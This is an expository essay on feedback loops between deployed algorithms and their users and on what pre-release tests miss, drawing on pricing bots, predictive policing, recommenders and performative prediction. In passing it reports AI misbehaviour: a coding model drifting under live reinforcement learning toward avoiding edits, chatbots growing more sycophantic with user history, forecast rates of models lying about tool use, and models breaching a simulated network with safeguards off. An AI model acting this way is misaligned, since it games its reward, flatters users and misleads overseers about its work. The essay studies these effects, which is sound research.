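# Feedback loops between deployed algorithms and their users, and the limits of testing before deployment

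## What a feedback loop is and what a pre-deployment test measures

In a feedback loop between an algorithm and its users, the algorithm's outputs change what people do, and their changed behaviour then changes the outputs. Recommender systems, credit scores, pricing programs and chatbots all enter such loops after release. For example, a recommendation affects what someone watches, which then affects the next recommendation. A loop can also form between two algorithms. Developers usually test these systems before release, when nobody is responding to them yet, and researchers disagree about how much such tests reveal about the system in use.

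The pricing rules of two booksellers on Amazon formed a feedback loop simple enough to work through by hand. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a Berkeley biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he checked the page daily until he had worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

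Each rule is sensible if the rival's price stays fixed. If bordeebook asks $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83, which makes its copy the cheapest new one. If profnath asks $100, bordeebook's rule gives $127.06. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book, needed the margin because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere first, and counted on its many good ratings to attract a buyer. A programmer who tested either rule on a list of rival prices would have found nothing wrong.

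Together, the rules multiply each price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in each round. A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,080 after ten rounds. After about 52 rounds, a little over seven weeks at one round a day, it reaches $23,698,655.93, the actual peak price on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's.

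This was a reinforcing loop, which enlarges an initial change. An extra dollar on either price became an extra $1.27 one round later and $1.61 the round after that. A damping loop shrinks an initial change. If bordeebook had set its price halfway between a cost of $40 and profnath's price, an extra dollar would have become 50 cents, then 25, and both prices would have settled near $40 wherever they started.

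Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, but Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that other writers use the same words for loops with good and bad results. Pagan and colleagues also warn against equating reinforcement with a runaway. The two are equivalent only in linear systems, where effects stay proportional to causes at any size. A price ceiling in either program, the sanity check that Eisen found missing, would have made the spiraling prices level off. A loop that pushes back against a change does not always steady the system, since it can overshoot and oscillate. In one of the paper's simulations, a recommender served 1,000 users from two groups of nearly equal size. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. One group shrank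 from 504 people to 89, and the system was stable at that level.

Both pricing programs were adaptive algorithms, whose outputs change in response to what users or other algorithms do, without an engineer changing the code. The programmer's check against a list of prices would have been an isolated test. This is a test before release in which the responses of users and other algorithms are absent, recorded earlier or fixed by the tester. Pagan and colleagues borrow the engineering term "open loop" for a system whose outputs do not return as inputs. An isolated test examines an open loop, and release closes it. The bookseller's isolated test would have been right about the pricing rule for as long as the rule ran, but as a forecast of the price it would have been off by about a quarter after one round and by a factor of ten after ten rounds.

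### How a deployed system adapts

Retraining is the most familiar way a feedback loop forms. The developer periodically refits the model on data gathered since the last time, and a loop forms if the model's own decisions shaped those data. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, and an employer learns about the skills only of the people it hired. Pagan and colleagues point out that if new records arrive regardless of what the model decided, retraining changes the model over time but creates no loop of this kind.

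Some developers now update their models almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor updated Composer, the model that writes and edits its users' code. The company collected users' responses to the current version, converted them into rewards and adjusted the model towards outputs that earned more reward. It then tested the new version for regressions and released it, as often as every five hours, so a model tested one day would have been replaced by the next. At one stage the updates pushed Composer towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of replies containing edits fell until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

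A model can also respond to its users while its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same. A chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far and, in many products, on a stored profile of the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five language models for personal advice with and without this material. With a profile distilled from the student's conversations, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that belonged to no user, so the user was not the whole cause. The pricing programs also responded to new inputs without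 a change in parameters, but their input was a rival's price rather than a conversation.

Finally, people adapt to systems that do not change. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom-built music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes, while keeping the recommendations constant. Those who heard that the algorithm attended mainly to "likes" and "dislikes" used the buttons 1.9 times as much as those who heard that it attended mainly to listening time. Being told how an algorithm works in an experiment is a stronger cue than guessing how TikTok works, but nearly half the participants said they did similar things on their own platforms. Some ignored songs they enjoyed to avoid hearing too many like them.

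Each of these last two experiments measured half of a feedback loop. Jain and colleagues measured how a user's history changes the outputs, and Cen and colleagues measured how beliefs about an algorithm change the user's behaviour. To close the loop, the changed behaviour has to affect the outputs, which can happen without the model learning anything. Pagan and colleagues discuss a loan applicant who opens extra credit lines to improve the score a formula assigns. The same formula then gives the applicant a different score. Freezing a model's parameters therefore stops retraining and continuous updating but leaves the other two routes open.

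### What the common tests hold fixed

Most tests before release belong to one of five kinds, and each leaves a different part of the loop out.

| Test | What happens in it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The model predicts outcomes for past cases kept out of its training | The cases and their outcomes, which arose under earlier decisions |
| Benchmark questions | The model works through a set list of questions or tasks | The list; no user reacts to the answers |
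| Replayed logs | A new model writes a reply inside an old conversation | Everything the user wrote, in response to an older model |
| Simulated users | The system deals with a program that plays the user | The program's manner of responding |
| Closed copy of a live system | Bots or models act on a platform or network cut off from the public | The behaviour given to the bots, and the absence of everyone else |

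In *Shadow of the smart machine*, Veale writes that held-out data give a good snapshot of performance, but that decisions about insurance or employment change how people act, and so change the next batch of inputs. He cites guides to improving one's credit score as evidence. The result is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it meets in use. Distribution shift has many causes, such as a new season or a war, and it is called a feedback loop when the system itself is the cause.

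Benchmarks leave out the user. This matters little for an image classifier or a spam filter, which *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) describes as static systems, evaluated by checking whether each input yields the correct output. It matters more for an agent, a model that takes a series of actions and chooses each based on the result of the last. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, object that benchmarks treat the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool as noise to eliminate, when that variety often determines whether a deployment succeeds. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues in statistical terms that once users adapt to a language model, the model becomes part of the process that generates the data, and a benchmark score does not estimate any quantity of the deployed system.

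Replaying logged conversations tests a new model on messages from real users, but those users were talking to an older model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the older model's reply and having the candidate model write a new one. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. The user's earlier messages stay unchanged, including those provoked by the older model's habits, and the test stops before the user can answer the new reply. OpenAI lists users adapting to a new model among the sources of error.

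A simulated user responds to the system being tested. In the benchmark τ-bench, for instance, one language model plays an airline or retail customer while another plays the service agent. The customer's responses depend on what the agent does, so the test includes one turn of the feedback loop, but the tester sets the rule that produces those responses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put 451 people in the customer's place and found the simulated customers too cooperative and too uniform. Even a perfect imitation of a customer's first call would leave out anything the customer learns over repeated calls.

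Adding people to a test does not necessarily make it interactive. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) classify a study in which people rate single replies as static, but say an automated test can be interactive if its simulated user adapts over many turns.

One way to test a change before deployment is to run it on a closed copy of the platform, with bots in place of users. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a simulation in which bots befriend, message and try to scam one another on Facebook's own back-end code, isolated from real users. The paper distinguishes platform realism, the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, from end-user realism, the degree to which the bots behave like people. WW has platform realism because it runs on the real code. Engineers can test whether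 a change to the platform impedes a scammer bot without much end-user realism, but they need it to predict how the public will respond to a new feature.

The same gap is starker in security testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model attempts a complete attack. AISI notes that these ranges lack active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the newest range, Zero Energy, which reproduces a company network whose design had passed a security review and has no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke through it. This is strong evidence of what the models can do to a network, but weaker evidence of what happens when a defender sees the attack and responds.

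### A single output, a rate, an effect on people

Whether a test predicts how a deployed system will behave depends on what one asks it to predict. The narrowest target is a single output, such as tomorrow's price or the next reply to a particular user. Predicting a single output is sometimes possible even with a feedback loop. Once Eisen knew both sellers' pricing rules, he could predict their prices to the fifth significant digit. A test of one seller's algorithm in isolation lacked the other seller's rule. Chatbot replies are often hard to predict for a different reason. Schwartz and Waters note that generative models produce their outputs partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different replies. Failure to predict one reply is therefore not evidence of a feedback loop, because it would occur even if users never changed.

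The rate of a behaviour across many conversations is easier to predict than any individual reply, because chance averages out. OpenAI uses replays to estimate such rates. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company registered forecasts of how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would appear, including lying about the use of tools. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Its forecasts also go wrong if the mix of conversations changes enough, which can happen as users adapt to the model.

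Effects on people are the hardest to measure before deployment. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a test can detect manipulative language in a reply but not whether it changed the reader's decision. Some harms also build up over many replies that each look harmless, as when a user comes to depend on a companion chatbot over weeks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, adds that the effects of a loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. Schwartz and Waters therefore want evidence from long-running studies at many sites, which could show, for example, whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework. Isolated tests can still help. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that where experiments with people have established that a certain model behaviour produces a certain effect, an easy-to-run static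 test for the behaviour can serve as a proxy for the effect. The proxy remains valid as long as people keep reacting in the same way.

People have drawn four different conclusions from these facts. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, argue that nobody can yet reliably predict how adaptive algorithms and human behaviour will interact, so isolated tests cannot forecast what such systems will do. Researchers on performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it predicts, argue that testers can model this response and build it into the test. Others, including Jackson and colleagues at Cursor, favour controlled live use because they think any stand-in for the user introduces errors that only real users remove. A fourth group, which also includes Matias and Wright, wants impact assessment and risk assessment to cover what testing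 cannot. Impact assessment is a documented process for identifying whom a system may affect and deciding what to do about it, and risk assessment is a structured estimate of how likely and how severe particular harms are.

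## The case that isolated tests cannot predict an adaptive algorithm

Matias and Wright's claim about prediction applies to the current state of science. It rests partly on *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021), in which Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued that researchers cannot currently tell whether a given algorithm will promote or hinder the spread of misinformation. In *Study of Social Media, Collective Behavior Should be a 'Crisis Discipline'*, Hendrix (2021) quotes Bak-Coleman's complaint that people have adopted technology that alters behaviour worldwide "without a theory of what will happen".

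Matias returned to the point in a 2023 essay for *Nature*, *Humans and Algorithms Work Together — So Study Them Together*, which opens with a lawsuit against Google by the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, who died in the 2015 Paris attacks. The family alleged that YouTube's algorithms had promoted Islamic State videos. Discussing the essay in *Bridging Adaptive Algorithms and the Public Good*, an episode of the podcast Human Centered, Matias considers whether YouTube could change its algorithms to prevent such a tragedy and answers that "we don't really have the science to do that". Matias and Wright cite the geographer Rob Kitchin for the stronger view that general knowledge about how to change an algorithm's behaviour might be unattainable.

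Four arguments support the claim: users' responses do not exist before release, early accidents can decide the outcome, small errors in a forecast can grow, and components that work alone can fail together. The arguments rule out different kinds of forecast, and some rule out less than they seem to.

### Responses that do not exist before release

Before release, even a tester who knows every line of an adaptive algorithm's code doesn't have one of its inputs, the behaviour of its users. Repairs have the same problem. In 2012, after pressure from advocacy groups, Instagram restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. According to Matias and Wright, the people promoting it adapted to the restrictions and became more popular. Larger repairs also call for caution. When Cheong and Jones called for an immediate reduction in the scale of online networks, Bak-Coleman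 and Bergstrom (2021) warned in *Reply to Cheong and Jones* that hasty restructuring might not reduce the danger, since rapid shocks to complex systems often cause cascading failures.

An experiment on Reddit shows how a forecast can fail even when the forecasters know roughly how the algorithm works. In *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, Matias (2023) worked with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a news forum with 14 million subscribers. The moderators listed tabloids and other outlets that readers often reported as inaccurate. When someone posted a link to one of these, a program randomly chose between doing nothing, showing readers a message encouraging them to fact-check the article, and showing the same message with a suggestion to consider voting the article down. The experiment covered 1,104 discussions.

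Matias and the moderators feared that the fact-checking message would backfire by drawing more comments, which would make the article look popular and lead Reddit's ranking algorithm to promote it. Matias's preregistered analysis found no clear effect on rankings. But treated and untreated articles competed in the same ranking, so treating one group affected the outcomes of the other, which is called interference. A later, exploratory analysis that allowed for interference found that the message lowered an article's position by as much as 25 places out of 300, enough to take it off the first page. Adding the suggestion to vote the article down, which Matias had expected to push articles lower still, had no discernible effect on their position.

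The exploratory result deserves less weight than a registered one, and it comes from one forum in 2016. But the mistaken forecast fairly clearly came from not knowing how readers would vote. Reddit had published 12 lines of incomplete and outdated code, which ranked posts by age and by upvotes minus downvotes. The message reduced vote scores, and under the published rule a lower score means a lower position, so anyone who had foreseen the votes could have worked out the direction of the effect from the code. Matias notes that algorithms are highly predictable in laboratory conditions, where the researcher supplies the behaviour they respond to.

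*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, by Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, shows how logs from a live system can mislead even though they record real responses. In its example, a film service sorts viewers into those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy and those who click on anything. One viewer likes four-fifths of the horror films and a fifth of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service concludes that she clicks on anything and shows her equal amounts of both genres. She then likes half of what she sees (0.5 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 1/5). If she ignores all the comedies, even those she likes, the service shows her 99% horror, and she likes nearly four-fifths of what she sees. The service also gains, because it earns a payoff from every click.

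Suppose the service considers a new algorithm that shows fewer toxic films. If that removes the horror films this viewer likes, she may start clicking on comedies instead, but the logs contain no sign that she would. The paper proves that such a service can correctly predict its clicks under the old algorithm and still wrongly expect the new one to reduce them when it would increase them. In the general version of the model, the error can be arbitrarily large.

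The difficulty disappears if viewers simply click on what they like without planning ahead, so its practical importance depends on how many people plan. In the music-player experiment described earlier, nearly half the participants reported similar planning on their own platforms, but their answers do not show how much this behaviour distorts the data. The missing input is therefore a strong objection to forecasting what will happen when a company changes an algorithm and its users respond, but a weak objection to forecasting next week's clicks under an algorithm that people already use and understand.

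### Early accidents that decide the outcome

Even a tester who knew exactly how users respond might be unable to predict the final outcome, because it can depend on early, often accidental, events. This is called path dependence, and the standard model of it is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. A recommender that suggests songs in proportion to their past plays works in much the same way, with songs as colours and plays as balls.

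After two draws the urn holds three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black. The probability of drawing two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of two blacks is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so every number of reds from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). As the draws continue, red's share settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

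The share settles because each new ball changes it less than the one before. The first draw moves red's share from a half to either a third or two-thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Starting with more balls therefore removes most of the uncertainty. If the urn begins with 100 balls of each colour, red's final share has about a 95% chance of lying between 43% and 57%. In this model, a new song on a new platform is much harder to forecast than an established one.

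Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use the urn to study software that tells police where to patrol. Each ball is a recorded incident in one of two areas. Each day one officer visits an area, chosen at random in proportion to the records, and adds a record if she finds a crime. Suppose that crime is equally common in both areas. If the officer visited each area equally often regardless of the records, the data would eventually reveal that the crime rates are equal. Under the urn's rule the data never reveal this, because the area with more records receives more visits and so generates more records. The long-run split of patrols is a random draw whose odds depend only on the initial records.

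When crime rates differ even slightly, the long-run result does not depend on chance. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the software eventually sends every patrol to the second area, with probability 1. A tester who understood the loop could predict this bad outcome with certainty.

It may also take a very long time. On average, the quieter area's records grow as the 10/11 power of the busier area's, so the ratio between them halves only when the busier area's records have multiplied by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Starting from 100 records in each area, a single officer would need thousands of years to get that far. A larger gap in crime rates or more recorded incidents would shorten the wait. Software that discards old records would also shorten it, because the early records would stop influencing each area's share.

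Lum and Isaac had already found a loop of this kind by simulation in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other cities used to direct patrols, on Oakland's records of drug crime. They compared the areas it chose with estimates of drug users' locations based on public health data. The program would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. When simulated patrols added new records, the program's predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

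Ensign and colleagues fed the same data into their urn but gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the Oakland area with the most recorded incidents, which they call Top1, to the area in second place and to a randomly chosen area. The table gives Top1's long-run share of patrols. The figures in the third row come from applying the paper's formula to its estimated crime rates. The formula doesn't account for the disappearance of records.

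| Records the model learns from | Top1 against second place | Top1 against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| None: patrols match the estimated crime rates | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Incidents found by officers | 100% | 100% |
| Officers' finds and residents' reports, equally weighted | about 60% | about 66% |
| Either kind of data, with a correction for patrol frequency | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Residents' reports weaken the loop because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In this model, the reports reduce the error from about 40 percentage points to between three and five. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that residents in every area report crime at its true rate and that patrols do not affect their reporting.

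The correction removes the remaining error by discarding some of the incidents officers find. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the program discards 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. With equal crime rates, the first area then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 of its incidents and the second 0.1 × 0.9, so each contributes 9%. Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, changing only the data it received. Across 300 simulated year-long runs, the ordinary program's patrol shares varied widely between runs. With the correction, they fluctuated around the right level. Ensign and colleagues warn that the method might fail if recorded crime does not track actual crime, and there is considerable evidence that recorded crime does not.

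A conventional test on held-out data could easily miss this fault. PredPol predicts where incidents will be recorded, and when patrols follow its predictions, the records tend to match them. But Ensign and colleagues found the fault and a remedy without sending out any officers, by analysing the feedback loop rather than the program alone.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the MusicLab experiment, the classic source of evidence for path dependence among real people. On the experiment's website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight parallel "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.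 Every world started with no downloads, and participants could not see into the others.

The same 48 songs finished in different orders in different worlds. In a later article for the *New York Times Magazine*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro. It ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another. The song and the website were the same in both worlds, and the site's counts and the choices of early visitors were enough to produce the different ranks.

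The people who chose independently were in effect an isolated test, because they couldn't see other users' responses, and their choices had some predictive value. The best songs rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well. According to Watts, a song in the independent group's top five had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a given world, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random. MusicLab therefore supports a narrower claim than the urn might suggest. When the options differ in quality, an isolated test can often identify likely successes and failures, but it gives little guidance about the large group in the middle.

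### Small errors that grow

Path dependence needs chance events, but a system can be unpredictable without them if small differences in its starting point grow quickly into large ones. Mathematicians call this chaos when the system stays within bounds. The runaway book prices on Amazon were not chaotic, because errors grew at the same rate as prices, so a 1% error in the starting price would have remained a 1% error in every later price. If an error in a chaotic system doubles each round, a starting error of one part in a million exceeds half the full range after 19 rounds. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four rounds.

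Learning algorithms can behave chaotically even in simple games. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied two players who repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors and gradually shift towards the moves that have earned them more. In the ordinary game, where a tie is worth nothing, their strategies cycle in a regular way. If a tie instead gives one player a small gain and the other an equal loss, the strategies can change chaotically, so that two games that begin with almost the same strategies soon play out very differently.

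This does not happen in every game. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), Galla and Farmer randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves and let both players learn from experience. Players who quickly forgot old results tended to settle on the same strategies wherever they started. With longer memories, players whose interests mostly coincided could settle on any of a huge number of strategy combinations, so the outcome was again path dependent. Players with long memories and opposed interests tended not to settle at all, and their behaviour could be so complicated that it was effectively random.

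Piliouras and Yu found a similar boundary in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022). They studied several predictors that forecast the same outcome and all influence it through their predictions. The predictors converge on a stable and optimal result if they adjust cautiously after each round, but their predictions can become chaotic if they adjust too fast.

None of these papers studied a deployed system, so they show that chaos is possible but not how common it is. They identify conditions to look for: several learners, opposed interests, long memories and large adjustments. Competing pricing or trading programs fit these conditions better than a recommender that updates slowly on the averaged behaviour of millions of people. Where chaos occurs, it limits forecasts only beyond a certain horizon, which depends on how fast errors grow. A tester who checks the system's state every few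 rounds can keep making good short-term forecasts.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Large recommender systems consist of several algorithms in sequence. Typically, fast programs called nominators pick a few candidates from millions of items, and a slower program called a ranker chooses among them. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, observes that such a pipeline is much harder to analyse as a whole than one component at a time.

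Two components that test well separately can make a bad system. Suppose a ranker works well except that it always ranks videos with sensational titles first, and these make up 1% of the catalogue. Its developers test it on sets of ten random videos. About 90% of the sets contain no sensational title, so the ranker scores about 90%. Another team tests a nominator by checking whether its ten candidates include a video the user would love, and they nearly always do. But the nominator learned from past clicks, and its candidates nearly always include a sensational title too. When the two programs run together, they recommend the wrong video almost every time.

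Hron, Krauth and colleagues proved in *On Component Interactions in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2021) that training each nominator independently can leave the whole system performing about as badly as one that recommends at random. Both examples are evidence against testing components separately, but a company could discover either failure before release by running its own components together. The argument is stronger when some components belong to someone else, as with the two booksellers, because no single company can assemble the whole system in advance.

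Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the number of users, who are also components of the system, matters in itself. Hendrix reports that they describe the growth of human social networks as an expansion by eight orders of magnitude, which is "certain to have functional consequences". One reason is that a small change in individual behaviour can push a large group across a threshold. For example, if each person who shares a rumour causes an average of 0.9 others to share it, a rumour started by one person reaches about ten people before it dies out (1/(1 − 0.9)). If a redesign raises the average to 1.1, the rumour can keep spreading until it runs out of new people. A test on isolated users would correctly measure a 22% increase in sharing, but that sounds modest, and recognising its importance would require a model of the network.

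### What remains predictable

Even if these arguments are right, some things about an adaptive algorithm may still be predictable. For example, the final share of red in a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour is unpredictable, but its probabilities are known exactly. Red has a 10% chance of ending up below 10%, and an 80% chance of ending up between 10% and 90%. A regulator who wanted to know how often such a system would nearly eliminate one of its options could calculate this exactly before the first draw.

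The forecast for a single urn also improves quickly. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 70 of them red, the final share of red balls has about a 95% chance of lying between 61% and 79%. The outcome is most uncertain at release, when a company relying on isolated tests has to make its forecast. A few weeks of observation after release may improve the forecast more than any amount of extra testing beforehand.

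Averages can also be stable when individual events are not. In the chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors, nobody can forecast a player's strategy far ahead, but the equations imply that in the long run each player will choose each move a third of the time. The design of a system can have predictable effects as well. Salganik and colleagues ran MusicLab in two forms, one that showed the songs in a random arrangement with their download counts and one that listed them in order of popularity. The ordered list made success more unequal and the winners less predictable. A designer who knew this could predict that sorting by popularity would strengthen the feedback loop, even without knowing which song would be the next hit.

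All these forecasts require a correct account of how people respond, and a slight error in it can change the answer completely. The standard urn assumes that the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its number of balls. Suppose the chance is instead proportional to that number raised to some power. If the power is above 1, one colour eventually takes every draw, and if it is below 1, the two shares converge on a half each. Every final share is equally likely only if the power is exactly 1. An isolated test provides no evidence about the power, because the power depends on how strongly people follow the crowd. The MusicLab experiment could measure that behaviour because it ran eight copies of the same market with thousands of real people, whereas a company normally releases its product into one market.

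The claim that isolated tests cannot predict outputs is therefore strongest for what happens to a particular item or person in a new system, over any period long enough for early differences to build up. It is weaker for very good and very bad options, for averages, and for established systems whose users have stopped adjusting. It fails for outcomes that a known feedback loop makes inevitable, such as the concentration of patrols in Ensign and colleagues' model.

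The distinction affects who is responsible. Matias and Wright report that Nick Clegg, then a Facebook executive, argued that the company was less responsible for the results because its predictable algorithms respond to unpredictable people. That defence is reasonable for an accident that nobody could have foreseen in a single run, but not for a harm whose probability the company could have estimated, or for a design known to amplify whatever people happen to do first.

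Matias and Wright allow for such estimates. They expect that simulations, mathematical proofs and theories of social behaviour might eventually provide general knowledge about feedback. They also accept that developers can test a recommender on software that imitates people reading a news feed, though they write that the test's value will depend on how realistic it is.

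## The case that user response can be modelled and built into the test

Economists have long asked whether a forecast can be correct if people change their behaviour in response to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the question to a 1928 work by Oskar Morgenstern. He argued that people's reactions to any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would necessarily invalidate it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a public forecast of prices can come true even when people react to it, and Herbert Simon proved the same for elections.

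Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters change their minds when they read it. A forecast of 0% is either right or too low, and a forecast of 100% is either right or too high. If the actual share responds without sudden jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the forecast cannot go from too low to too high without being exactly right at some point. There is therefore at least one forecast the newspaper could publish that would still be correct after voters reacted to it.

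The proof requires a bounded outcome and a continuous response. If a forecast of 50% or more makes the candidate's supporters complacent, so she gets 45%, and any lower forecast rouses them, so she gets 55%, then no forecast is correct. Even when a correct forecast exists, the proof doesn't show how to find it without knowing how voters respond.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about government policy. Economists estimated how households and firms had behaved under past policies and used the estimates to forecast the effects of new ones. Lucas objected that behaviour depends partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the estimated relationships. For example, firms may hire more after an unexpected burst of inflation, but if the government raises inflation every year, firms come to expect it and the extra hiring disappears. Lucas wanted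 economists to model people's goals and expectations and use them to predict responses to a policy nobody had tried. The film service described earlier made the mistake Lucas criticised when it judged a new algorithm by clicks under the old one.

### A model that changes its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought these ideas into machine learning. Their central device is the distribution map, written D(θ). It takes the parameters of a model, θ, and returns the distribution of data that will appear once that model is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that it brings about:

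PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Here the loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on one data point. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. An isolated test on held-out data changes only the first θ, since the data were collected with an older model, or no model, in use.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that forecasts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high forecasts more prominently. Suppose the average watch time of one video, in minutes, is 10 plus 0.5 times the forecast. The 0.5 is the sensitivity of the outcome to the forecast. Data from before the platform used any forecasts show an average of 10 minutes, so an isolated test supports a forecast of 10. When the platform deploys that forecast, people watch for 15 minutes on average.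 The platform retrains on the new data and forecasts 15, and the average rises to 17.5. Each round of retraining halves the distance to 20, the only forecast that equals the average watch time it produces (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20).

A tester who knew the formula could have found 20 before release by solving a single equation. This is the central argument for modelling the response. The isolated test supported a forecast of half the eventual outcome. Watching the first deployment would have reduced that error, whereas a correct model of the response would have eliminated it.

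Retraining does not always converge. The table shows successive forecasts when the sensitivity is 0.5, 1.2 or −1.2. In each column, the outcome of one round becomes the forecast for the next. The last column suits a navigation app that forecasts how many minutes longer than usual a route will take, because drivers avoid the route when the forecast is high and crowd onto it when it is low.

| Round | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 1.2 | Sensitivity −1.2 |
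|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | −2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | −4.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 15.9 |
| Forecast that would come true | 20 | −50 | 4.5 |

With sensitivity 1.2 the forecasts keep growing, and the only forecast that satisfies the equation is an impossible −50 minutes. In reality something would stop the growth. If nobody can watch for more than 60 minutes, for example, the forecast rises to 60 and stays there, where it is accurate. With sensitivity −1.2 the forecasts swing more and more widely around 4.5 minutes, although a forecast of 4.5 would have been accurate from the start.

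### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model. In the first column of the table, the stable forecast is 20. They proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The first quantity, ε, is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It is the greatest distance the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this distance by the least average movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. If every viewer watches half a minute longer for each extra minute in the forecast, ε is 0.5.

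The strong convexity of the loss, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The more sharply it curves, the less a small change in the data can move the best model. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit.

If the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε. The slope of the loss then changes by at most εβ, so the loss's lowest point, where retraining puts the next model, moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and they converge to the same model. In the watch-time example, with a loss of half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is that the sensitivity ε is below 1.

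Every part of the condition is needed. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, and retraining jumps between the two ends of the permitted range forever, however weak the response. But forecasts can sometimes be made to settle even when the condition fails. If the navigation app moved its forecast only halfway towards each new outcome, its forecasts would be 10, 4, 4.6 and 4.54, and would soon settle at the correct value. Moving halfway would not help the video platform with sensitivity 1.2, whose forecasts would still diverge, only more slowly.

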